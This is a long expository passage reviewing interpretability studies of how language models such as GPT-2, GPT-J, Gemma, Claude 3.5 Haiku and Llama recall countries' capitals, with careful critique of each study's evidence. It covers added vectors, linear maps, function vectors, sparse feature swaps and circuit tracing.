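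The change in layer 19 comes from the MLP. Let x̃ be the stream after the layer's attention heads have added their output. The MLP reads x̃ and adds its own output o:

o = MLP₁₉(x̃)

x = x̃ + o

Decoding x̃ gives "Poland", and decoding x gives "Warsaw". The vector o could contain "Warsaw" or something more general that moves the stream from any country towards its capital. To find out, Merullo and colleagues saved o and inserted it into a prompt that has nothing to do with capitals, a repeating string of the words "table mug free China". At the end of the string, the model is about to predict "China" again. If o contained "Warsaw", inserting it should make the model predict "Warsaw", but the model predicted "Beijing" instead.

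The researchers replaced the output of every MLP in layers 18 to 23 with o. This added o six times and removed whatever those MLPs would have contributed. Inserting o in only one layer raised the right answer's rank, but not to first.

Across all countries, the right capital became the top word in 21.3% of cases. The same method succeeded 53.5% of the time for capitalising a word and 7.8% for putting a verb in the past tense. The average reciprocal rank of the right capital improved from the equivalent of about 10th place to about 3rd. In about 37% of cases, the vector had no real effect, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to weak associations for countries that seldom appear in the training text. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalising words but had a very weak effect on capitals. The researchers suspect they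 may not have found the right layers for that model.

They also tested the vector on plain questions about capitals without a solved example. GPT-2 Medium tends to answer these with a full sentence ("The capital of Poland is Warsaw"), so it named the capital immediately in only 5.6% of cases. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 19 to 23 with o raised this to 33.0%. Part of this gain comes from the change in answer format, since the model could already name many of these capitals a few words later.

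Merullo and colleagues examined six more tasks layer by layer. They did not find the pattern when the model named a country's language, a person's nationality or an animal's broader category, tasks in which several inputs can share an answer. GPT-2 Medium still answered more than 70% of the language and nationality questions correctly, so it must solve them in some other way. The researchers conclude that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations, although noun plurals, which they also class as one-to-one, showed the pattern only some of the time.

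### What the vector cannot contain

A little algebra shows how much of the work o can do. Let u_w be the row of the unembedding matrix for the word w. Leaving aside normalisation and the later attention heads, the logit of w after adding o is

u_w·(x + o) = u_w·x + u_w·o

The last term is the same for every country, so the vector raises the logit of "Beijing" by the same amount whether the stream represents China or Poland. The vector therefore cannot link China to Beijing.

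A made-up example in three dimensions shows how "Beijing" can still be the top prediction. Suppose the coordinates measure how strongly the residual stream represents Poland, China and capital cities. The stream starts at x = (0, 3, 0), and the added vector is o = (0, 0, 4).

| Word | Row u_w | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | (0, 2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Beijing | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 7 |
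| Poland | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Warsaw | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 4 |

Adding o raises "Beijing" and "Warsaw" by 4 each. The result is "Beijing" because the representation of China already put it ahead of "Warsaw". Added to (3, 0, 0), the same vector would produce "Warsaw".

The measured ranks fit this account. Before the intervention, the right capital already ranked near the top of GPT-2 Medium's roughly 50,000 tokens, although the prompt never mentioned capitals. So the association between China and Beijing was at least partly present in the stream and the unembedding matrix, and o helped select the capital from the words associated with China. The same is true of fixed word vectors, where adding "Paris minus France" to Italy gives Rome only if the vectors for Italy and Rome already have the right relation to each other.

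The switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" may also be more gradual than it looks, because a list of top words changes only when one logit overtakes another, even if the gap has been closing for several layers. When Merullo and colleagues inserted o at different layers, the gap between country and capital closed gradually, and they suggest that several MLPs make similar small updates.

Other experiments support the broader idea that MLPs help to recall facts. When the prompt already states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the "Poland" stage disappears and "Warsaw" is the top prediction from layer 16. Removing late MLPs also reduces accuracy more when the model has to produce a word that is not in the prompt. The researchers removed 24 late MLPs from BLOOM and tested it on questions about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 17% when the model could copy the colour word from the prompt,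 and by 73%, to 1%, when it also had to capitalise the word. The results for capitals followed the same trend.

### A matrix and an offset

Adding a vector moves every country's representation by the same amount in the same direction, while a matrix can move each one differently. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a matrix and an offset could replace everything GPT-J does between processing a country's name and predicting its capital.

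Let s be the residual-stream vector at the last token of the country's name in an early layer, and let F(s) be the vector at the end of the prompt in the last layer, from which the model reads its answer. F includes all the attention heads and MLPs in between, so it is far from linear in general. Near a particular country s₀, however, one can approximate it by its slope:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

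where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. The matrix W is the Jacobian, which records how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. The researchers computed W and b for eight countries and averaged them. They then multiplied W by a constant:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The linear relational embedding (LRE) needs a constant, β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, because the slope underestimates how far the output moves from one country to another. For capitals, the real change was about 4.2 times the predicted one, whereas the ratio would be 1 for an exactly linear function. The approximation therefore captures the direction of the change much better than its size, but picking the top word depends mainly on direction.

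The paper measures the result by "faithfulness", the share of test cases in which LRE(s) and the full model give the same top word. Unlike faithfulness in the circuit studies, this measure involves no circuit or ablation.

For capitals, faithfulness was 0.88, averaged over 24 random choices of the countries used to build the map. The dataset contains only 24 countries. Each map used eight, leaving 16 for testing, and GPT-J named all 16 capitals correctly. The first token of the map's answer matched the model's for about 14 of those 16. Rewording the question made little difference, with four versions scoring from 0.84 to 0.87.

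Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards. Suppose s is the vector for Poland, o is the final vector that yields "Warsaw", and o′ is the one that yields "Beijing" when the prompt is about China. The change to s that should turn one answer into the other is

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W that uses only its strongest directions. The researchers added Δs to s and let GPT-J continue normally. For capitals, the intended answer came out on top in 99% of cases. They had chosen the layer and the number of directions to make this score as high as possible, which makes it somewhat flattering. After the edit, the answer also still comes from GPT-J's full, non-linear computation. The 99% thus shows that W identifies which changes in a country's vector matter for the capital, but it doesn't show that the rest of the computation is linear.

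The existence of a suitable matrix is weak evidence by itself. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the vectors for 200 countries can be linearly independent. If they are, some matrix sends each of them exactly to its capital, and another sends each of them to a capital chosen at random. W is stronger evidence because it comes from the model's own derivatives and works on countries outside the eight. Across all relation types, a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples did worse.

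Hernandez and colleagues compared the map with an offset alone, s + b, modelled on the vector arithmetic of Merullo and colleagues. The offset too agreed with the model less often than the map did. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because the offset was tested on a harder task. It had to get from a country's vector in an early layer to the final answer in one step, whereas the vector in GPT-2 Medium acted late in the network, when "Poland" was already the top-ranked token at the final position.

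A matrix does have a real advantage when countries share an answer. Suppose x₁ and x₂ represent Argentina and Mexico. Adding the same o to both can never make them equal, but a matrix can send both to "Spanish" by erasing their difference:

W(x₁ − x₂) = 0

This fits the results for languages. Merullo and colleagues did not find their pattern for the language task in GPT-2 Medium, but in GPT-J the linear map reached a faithfulness of 0.88 on it, the same as for capitals.

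Slightly under half of the 47 relations in the study had a faithfulness above 0.6. No linear method exceeded 0.06 for naming a company's chief executive, although GPT-J could name the right person for dozens of companies. The map for whether a single word is positive, negative or neutral scored 0.63 on faithfulness and 0.93 on the editing test. That faithfulness is surprisingly low, both because a single direction separated emotional words so well in GPT-2 small and because having only three possible labels makes a match by chance much more likely than it is for capitals.

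The maps can also recover facts that are present in the subject's vector but that the model does not output. When a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence again, GPT-J almost always continues with "Oslo". Applying the map for capitals to the vector at "England" typically puts "London" among the top three words. Across 11,891 such misleading prompts about various facts, GPT-J's top word was right 2% of the time and the map's top word was right 54% of the time.

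### Is the map really about capitals?

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested what such maps extract by applying the map for one relation to the subjects of another and counting correct answers. They scored each answer against the true one, so a map can lose points where the model itself is wrong.

A map that contained one specific relation should fail on all the others. Many maps did fail this way, but those for relations with a common property were often interchangeable. In GPT-J, the maps for the gender typically associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Relations whose answers are countries, including the country of a city and the country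 of a dish, formed a similar group. The same kind of grouping appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country of X", more than particular relations.

In the Capital-Country task, a linear map from Tirana to Albania might not be specific to capitals, since it could extract the country associated with any city, dish or landmark. For maps from countries to cities, Hernandez and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.92 for a country's largest city and 0.88 for its capital. In many countries these are the same city, so both maps might extract something like "the main city of X". Applying each map to countries where the two differ, such as Australia and Turkey, would test this.

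Christ and colleagues also found that the maps are highly redundant. Storing all 47 as separate matrices takes about 788 million numbers. The researchers trained a compact model with fewer than a million numbers to generate all the maps, and it gave more correct answers than the original maps, whose accuracy averaged 0.41. Its performance on unfamiliar subjects was modest. On a larger set of 79 relations, it answered 42% of the held-out questions correctly on average, compared with 30% for always giving each relation's most common answer.

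The method used in 2023 may partly explain why some relations resisted linear maps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) presents a theory in which a subject's vector contains the answer to each relation as a component that a linear probe can read. Its experiments used a separate probe for each relation, tested on subjects outside the training set. The average reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it always comes first, was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies in the best layer. These probes had far more examples than the eight used for each earlier map. But because the probes are trained, their success shows only that the answers are available in a linear form, while the Jacobian at least describes how the model's own output responds.

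### A vector that sets the task

A model can also infer the task from examples. After a list of ten countries with their capitals, GPT-J will usually complete an eleventh pair, even if the word "capital" never appears. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the signal that tells the model what to do with the last country. They built it in four steps:

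1. Run the model on 100 correct lists for a task and average each attention head's output at the final position. Call this average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers in other lists so that the countries and capitals no longer match. The model now has much less evidence of what the task is.
3. Run a shuffled list again with one head's output replaced by its ā, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
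4. Average this rise over many prompts and 18 tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effect.

In GPT-J, the researchers kept 10 of the 448 heads. These attend mostly to the answers in the list. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

v = Σ ā

The method uses the same ten heads for every task, so only the averages are specific to capitals. This reduces the risk that the heads were chosen to suit one task.

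The researchers gave GPT-J a country with no examples and added the vector v to the residual stream at the final position in layer 9 of 28. The model named the right capital in 83.2% of cases. Without a vector, its average accuracy over six tasks, including capitals, was 5.5%. These figures cover only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten examples, but including the others changed the results very little.

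The vector also worked in ordinary sentences that look nothing like the lists. Todd and colleagues counted how often the right capital appeared within the next ten tokens:

| Sentence, with a country in place of X | GPT-J | With the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited X, and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| If you ever travel to X, you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of X, | 7.4% | 72.4% |

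When the travel sentence mentions Italy, GPT-J recommends Florence without the vector and Rome with it. For Mongolia, GPT-J places the visitor from the first sentence in Ulaanbaatar.

Like the vector o, v might only make the names of capitals more likely. Decoding it through the unembedding matrix gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid as the top words. To test how much these words explain, the researchers constructed new vectors that decode to the same 100 top words with the same relative probabilities. For capitals, such a vector reached 58.1% accuracy, which is 70% of the original vector's accuracy. For antonyms, translation into French and three other word tasks, accuracy was between 4% and 24%. The capital-city task therefore gives the weakest support for the general conclusion that function vectors contain more than a list of likely answers. The 58.1% figure is also noisy,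 with a standard deviation of 18.5 points over five repetitions.

Todd and colleagues argue that some function vectors cannot be simple offsets. If adding a vector v turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Then 2v = 0, so v = 0. But a function vector for antonyms works in both directions. The argument does not apply to capitals, because "capital of" maps Poland to Warsaw but does not map Warsaw back to Poland.

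The other evidence for function vectors does include capitals. A function vector works best when added at the early and middle layers and has almost no effect at the late ones. If it directly raised the logits of certain words, it should work at the last layers too, so later components probably have to process it first. Part of the decline could also occur because the residual stream's vectors grow longer with depth in many transformers, so adding a vector of fixed size has less effect.

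With South Africa as the country, the vector raises the log probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "Johannesburg" by 4.2. The first tokens of "Durban", "Cape Town" and "Kimberley" have the next largest increases, while "London" and "Moscow" gain only 1.3 and 1.1. The vector's effect depends on the country, but it seems mostly to make cities in that country more likely, with a small preference for the capital. This resembles the broad properties that Christ and colleagues found in the linear maps.

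Function vectors can sometimes be combined. Todd and colleagues wanted GPT-J to read a list of countries and name the capital of the last one. They started with the vector for naming the capital of the first country, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. The sum achieved 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from examples of the last-country task and 32% for GPT-J given ten such examples. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the extracted vector did better, with 73% accuracy compared with 37% for the sum. Choosing a country from the list and finding its capital thus seem partly separable, though not equally in every model.

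Todd and colleagues extracted a function vector for sentiment from short treebank reviews labeled "positive" and "negative", but adding it to GPT-J had little effect. The top words it decodes to are "positive", "negative" and "neutral", so it contains the right vocabulary but still fails to start the task. A function vector is meant to make the model label the text at all, which is not the role of the sentiment direction, so this result is not a failure of that direction. The ten heads may also be a poor choice for sentiment, since the researchers picked them for their average effect over many tasks.

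### Three different claims

| | Added vector | Linear map | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Merullo and colleagues | Hernandez and colleagues | Todd and colleagues |
| Operation | x + o | βWs + b | h + v, then the remaining layers |
| Where it acts | Final position, late layers | From the country's name to the final output | Final position, early or middle layers |
| Result for capitals | 21.3% correct in GPT-2 Medium | 88% agreement with GPT-J | 83.2% correct in GPT-J |

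The percentages can't be used to rank the three methods because the tests differed. The added vector was tested on every country in the dataset, including those whose capitals GPT-2 Medium may never have learned, while the other two studies tested mainly questions that the model could already answer. The linear map also had to replace most of the model's computation, whereas the function vector only had to start it.

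All three descriptions could apply to one model. A function vector might set the task, the model's path from country to capital might then be nearly linear, and late MLPs might complete the change by adding similar vectors for every country. The function vector would then help determine which of Hernandez and colleagues' matrices W applies. One could check this by adding the function vector v to a prompt without examples, computing the Jacobian, and comparing it with the W from prompts that ask for a capital.

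Results on GPT-J suggest that the two kinds of vector do different things. Merullo and colleagues' late vector had only a very weak effect on capitals in this model, while Todd and colleagues' function vector reached 83.2%. The function vector left all the MLPs in place, so they could still look up the capital, whereas the late vector replaced several of them with a constant. This plausibly explains the gap, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because the prompts and the selection of countries also differed. Whether the model stores the country and the relation as separate features that one can edit independently is a further question.

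### Where does Warsaw come from?

None of the three accounts explains how the model gets from Poland to Warsaw. The added vector is the same for every country, so the choice of Warsaw must come from elsewhere. With a function vector, later layers have to find the capital. The linear map produces the right capital, but W summarises all the computation between an early layer and the output. The vector for Poland may already contain "Warsaw" in a form that W reads out, or W may itself contain the association, and faithfulness would be the same in either case.

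The same uncertainty arises with the Tirana prompt, where the look-up could happen at the city's name or at the end of the prompt. The layer-by-layer readings from GPT-2 Medium make the end more likely, because "Poland" becomes the top word there before "Warsaw" does. Merullo and colleagues note that other researchers had found a different mechanism, in which MLPs add facts to a subject's vector at the subject's position, and speculate that a model copies only the country's name forward when it has not been able to add such facts earlier.

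Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to isolate the look-up in a related task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia-2.8b gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Names of people suit this purpose because a single token is rarely enough. "Duncan" could be a first name or a surname, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can identify the person. The team's circuit has three stages:

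- **Combining the name.** In layers 0 and 1, attention heads bring the parts of the name together at its last token. The sport is not yet easy to read from the resulting vector.
- **Looking up the sport.** The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this vector into one from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
- **Reading it out.** Later heads, above all L16H20, copy the sport from the name to the end of the prompt.

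The evidence for the last stage is strong. The team replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards at the athlete's name with a linear classifier built, without training, from the weights of L16H20 and the unembedding matrix. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. This is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that the read-out can be linear, and it points to L16H20 as a component that performs it.

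The same classifier could read the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. Removing the attention heads' contributions from layer 2 onwards had only a slight effect, so MLPs at the name must do most of the look-up between layers 2 and 6. With both simplifications, accuracy was 85% when the look-up stopped at layer 6 and up to 94% when it included more layers. The classifier could also read the sport when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, which suggests that the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't require it.

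The experiments narrow the look-up to about five MLPs at one position, with a known input and output, but they don't show how those MLPs perform it. Google DeepMind located these layers as a preparatory step towards understanding how a model stores many facts in superposition, meaning that the facts share neurons instead of having one each. An explanation would have to show which neurons respond to a particular combination of names and how their outputs add up to "basketball".

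Models may recall capitals differently from athletes' sports. Many country names are a single token, so the model may not need to combine tokens before it recalls the capital. The experiment also used only three sports, while there are nearly 200 capitals, and a classifier that separates three sports need not identify the athlete. A comparable explanation for Poland would identify the MLP neurons that supply "Warsaw" and show that disabling them stops the model from naming Warsaw but still lets it name Beijing.

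## Can parts of a capital-city answer be changed one at a time?

The question "What is the capital of China?" combines a country with a relation. If a model also represents the two separately, replacing its representation of China with that of Nigeria should produce "Abuja", and replacing the capital relation with the language relation should produce "Chinese". This is a harder test than adding a function vector to a bare country name, because the prompt already contains a complete question and the experimenter must override one part without disturbing the other.

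### Reversing one attention head

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) was an early attempt at this kind of control and worked on whole attention heads. Its prompts stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer Warsaw, the capital stored in its weights, or London, the city in the prompt. Pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals gave nearly 63,000 prompts. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model named the prompt's city in 26% of cases and the stored capital in 43%. It favoured the stored capital more for countries that appear often in its training text.

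To find the heads behind each answer, the researchers took the vector h that a head adds to the residual stream at the final position and computed

s = h·u_London − h·u_Warsaw

where u is a word's row in the unembedding matrix. A positive s means that the head directly favours the prompt's answer, and a negative s that it favours the stored one. They computed s for all 384 heads on 200 prompts, half of which had produced each kind of answer. They then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by a constant α, which multiplies the head's whole output by α. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head, and a negative number reverses it.

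The most effective change was to multiply head 15.7, which promotes the stored answer, by −0.7. Over the full dataset, the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2% of answers and the stored capital fell from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model toward the stored capital was much harder, and strengthening the same head raised that answer only to 50%.

One head can therefore control which city the model names, but the size of the effect overstates how much the model normally depends on that head. Changing the multiplier on the head's output from 1 to −0.7 removes its contribution and then subtracts another 70% of it. The intervention also reduced the share of answers containing neither "Warsaw" nor "London" from about 31% to about 10%, so roughly a third of the gain came from these answers rather than from "Warsaw" changing to "London".

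Head 15.7 doesn't seem to be a general switch between memory and prompt. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset that covers products, people and other subjects, both the stored answers and the prompt's answers became less common, and invalid answers increased. The words the head most strongly promotes are mostly geographical, so it may simply supply place names that fit the country. A different head gave similar results on capitals, but the words it promoted had no obvious theme. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues later studied the same kind of conflict as a competition in which one mechanism comes to dominate the prediction.

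### Why use smaller units?

A single attention head can perform parts of the computation that one would like to change separately. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head, L9H8, that copies the country's name to the final position. When the researchers applied the head's weights to a country's vector and decoded the result, the right capital appeared among the top five words. L9H8 therefore also performs part of the look-up, and scaling it changes both functions at once. Another head in the same study, L10H0, is active in many tasks and seems to amplify whatever answer already scores highest. Reducing it would lower the score of "Beijing", but this would not show anything specific to capitals.

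An MLP is an even larger unit, with thousands of neurons. Single neurons are smaller, but many respond to several unrelated things, probably because of superposition.

Sparse autoencoders try to undo this. An autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list of feature values f, then rebuilds x from them:

f = g(Ex + c)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here g sets most values to zero, E and c are learned weights, and each feature i has its own direction dᵢ. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time. If the method works, one feature might be active on mentions of China and another on capital cities. An experimenter can then change the value of f for one feature without changing it for the others.

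### Exchanging China for Nigeria

In 2025, Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used such features to look for separate groups for countries and relations in Gemma 2 2B. They studied ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and language). For each combination, they found the groups as follows:

1. Run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three solved examples, and record the values of 16,384 features in each layer.
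2. Keep every feature that is among the five strongest at any token.
3. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their values across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
4. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text.
5. Treat each set of linked features as a group, and set the group to zero to see how much the model's prediction changes.

Each prompt produced about 70 groups, but only two or three had a large effect. Removing the China group reduced the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to almost nothing, and the top answers became Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The model still gave a capital, but for the wrong country. When the capital group was removed, the model had no clear answer, and its top predictions were "the", "China" and "Beijing", at 6% to 12% each. Removing the currency group had a smaller effect, lowering the probability of "Yuan" from 80% to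 59%.

A high correlation between the features in a group is weak evidence that they work together. Two features that are both active only at the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. A chain of linked features may also be the same information at successive layers of the residual stream. The groups are better understood as collections of related information than as circuits with steps.

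For the swaps, the researchers used a differently worded question, set one group to zero and amplified another. These were the results for the question about China's capital:

| Removed | Amplified | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nigeria | Abuja (87%) |
| Capital | Language | Mandarin (32%) |
| Capital | Currency | Yuan (15%) |
| China and capital | Nigeria and language | English (71%) |
| China and capital | Nigeria and currency | Naira (34%) |

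Across all combinations, changing the country succeeded in 96% of 270 tests, changing the relation in 92% of 60, and changing both in 90% of 540. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 93%, 97% and 92%.

These rates are probably somewhat too high. Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that gave the most successes, and they do not describe testing that choice on separate prompts. In 12 of the 270 country tests, the swap should not change the answer, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and English is the expected language for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers also do not report swaps with random groups of features, although the dozens of other groups that had little effect when removed serve as a partial control.

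The averages also hide large differences. When both parts changed, every test for a capital succeeded, but only 11% of tests for Russia's currency did. The replication of these double swaps in the 9-billion-parameter model is less convincing than it looks, because six of the smaller model's eight scores below 100% are identical in the larger one, including the 11% for Russia. Two different models could fail equally often, but so many exact matches are a reason to check for a reporting error.

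The country and relation swaps also test different things. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the model's first layer, where changing China to Nigeria is much like typing "Nigeria" in the prompt. A model that can name both capitals should answer "Abuja" whatever method it normally uses. The relation groups appear only from layer 14 onwards, so replacing one changes a later part of the computation. But the relation groups may work mainly by making a class of answers more likely. After the switch from capital to language, "English" had a probability of 25%, close to the 32% for "Mandarin". This resembles the effect of the fixed vector that promotes all capitals in GPT-2.

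### Does Claude go through Texas?

Some questions require a fact that is in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, perhaps from similar sentences in its training text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for an internal representation of Texas and then replaced it.

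They worked through a substitute model, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Its main part is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activation it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. In layer ℓ, the features read the residual stream xₗ:

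aₗ = g(Eₗxₗ)

The predicted output of the MLP in that layer is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖₗaₖ

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but it only roughly reproduces the MLPs it replaces. In an 18-layer test model, replacing all the MLPs with the best transcoder preserved the top prediction on 50% of the prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

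To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. They keep the attention weights from the original run and add an error term in each layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the copy's prediction of it. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same answer as the original. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features are right.

With attention fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is linear. If a source feature has activation a and the total weight from it to the target is w, the edge between them is a·w. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented example, a Texas feature receives 3 from Dallas features, 1 from features for "state" and 2 from error terms. Its total input is 6, and the third that comes from error terms is unexplained.

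### The graph and the swap

Lindsey and colleagues removed the less important features and sorted the rest by hand into groups with related meanings. In the resulting graph, Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin", both directly and through features specific to that word. The graph also has an edge directly from Dallas to the "Austin" features.

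The researchers tested this graph in Claude itself. They set groups of features to −2 times their normal value and measured the effect on the other groups and on the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features also suppressed the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals. The model then answered "Albany" (34%) or "Sacramento" (33%), which are capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features instead made "Texas" the top answer, at 66%. One would expect this pattern if the model represents the state and the request for a capital separately.

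For the swap, they ran a similar prompt about Oakland, took the features for California, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing Texas. They did the same with places from other prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results, with the Texas features at −2× throughout:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | +2× | Sacramento (97%) |
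| Georgia | +2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | +8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | +8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | +8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas in every case, so some part of Claude's computation after "Texas" must accept other places as input, including a country and a former empire. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". The results for California and Georgia are good evidence that the features the researchers labelled "Texas" play the role of the state in this prompt.

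### How much of the answer goes through Texas?

The swap does not show that the route through Texas supplies most of the signal for the normal answer, because the interventions are stronger than anything in the original run. In an invented example, the Texas route adds 1 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut from Dallas adds 4. Setting Texas to zero would leave "Austin" at 4, and the model would still answer correctly. Setting it to −2× would lower "Austin" to 2, because the Texas route would contribute −2. If California works as Texas does, activating it at +8× would add 8 to "Sacramento", and the swap would succeed even though the shortcut supplied 80% of the original signal.

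In this simple picture, one can calculate how small the Texas route could be. Let it contribute t and the shortcut d. With the replacement at strength r, the new capital wins if

r·t > d − 2t

So t must be more than a fifth of t + d when r = 2, but only more than an eleventh when r = 8. Claude's computation is not this linear, and California may not have the same effect on "Sacramento" as Texas has on "Austin". Still, the calculation shows why the swaps at +2× are better evidence than those at +8×. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places outside the United States need more strength because they fit less naturally into a computation about states.

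The experiments support the conclusion that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist in Claude. To measure how much each contributes, one could set the Texas features to zero instead of multiplying them by −2, or block only the direct edge from Dallas and leave the Texas route intact. The answer may also come from more than two routes. *Summing Up the Facts* reports four independent mechanisms for recalling facts such as the country of the Colosseum. Each may be too weak alone, but their contributions add up to the right answer.

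Errors in the substitute model also limit the explanation. A part of Claude's representation of Texas that the transcoder misses ends up in the error terms, where nobody can interpret it, and suppressing the Texas features leaves that part in place. This may be one reason strong interventions are necessary. The graph also treats attention weights as fixed, so it can show what a head carries from Dallas to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attends to Dallas.

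Some of the apparent confirmation is automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues change features over a range of layers, they hold the model's activations in that range at the altered values, so direct effects on other features there must match the graph. They point this out and put more weight on changes in Claude's answers, which are not guaranteed in this way. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which reduces the risk of fitting the explanation to the results. But they selected the Dallas prompt because the method worked on it, and they say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

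### Finding Texas in ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons often used an MLP's final output, whose coordinates have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just after the MLP's non-linear step, where each coordinate is a neuron. On a subject–verb agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of these neurons reproduced almost all of the model's performance, and the circuits were about as small as those made from sparse features.

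Neurons are already part of the model, so analyzing them requires no substitute and introduces no error term. Arora and colleagues still needed a linear approximation to estimate which neurons matter, but tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups from the Claude study: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling each group changed the top answer as its label predicted, except for the state group, which did not change it. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons produced the capitals of other states.

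Arora and colleagues find it striking that the same six groups appear in a different model. The match is less surprising because they already knew the groups from the earlier study and used only 9% of the neurons their method had selected. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un". The researchers also set each group's strength separately, from −4 to 4 times its normal activity.

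Their test of a single neuron avoids most of these problems. Neuron L23N8079 responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The researchers varied its activity from zero to twice the normal level on all 50 questions, without reversing it. For most questions, some setting in that range changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron thus consistently affects whether the model names the state or its capital. But this doesn't explain how Llama links Texas to Austin, because the same neuron acts on questions about many states.

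The same team later automated the grouping in *ADAG* (2026). On the Dallas question, steering a group labelled "capital city first token" gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%, which agrees with the results from the single neuron and from Claude. But many of the automatic groups concerned other states and hardly affected the answer. Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the most likely answer at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" second. The diagram with six groups leaves out much of what is active in the model, though much of that activity has little effect.

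### The same capital in different languages

If neurons represent the United States and Washington as concepts, a model should use some of the same neurons in every language. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Language Gap* with Alibaba's multilingual model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

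The researchers traced important neurons backwards from the answer, much as in the Dallas studies. They found neurons for the United States and for Washington that were active in several languages. In Italian, however, the model activated a group of neurons for Canada. When they multiplied the activity of the United States neurons by 10 and the Canada neurons by −10, the Italian answer became "Washington".

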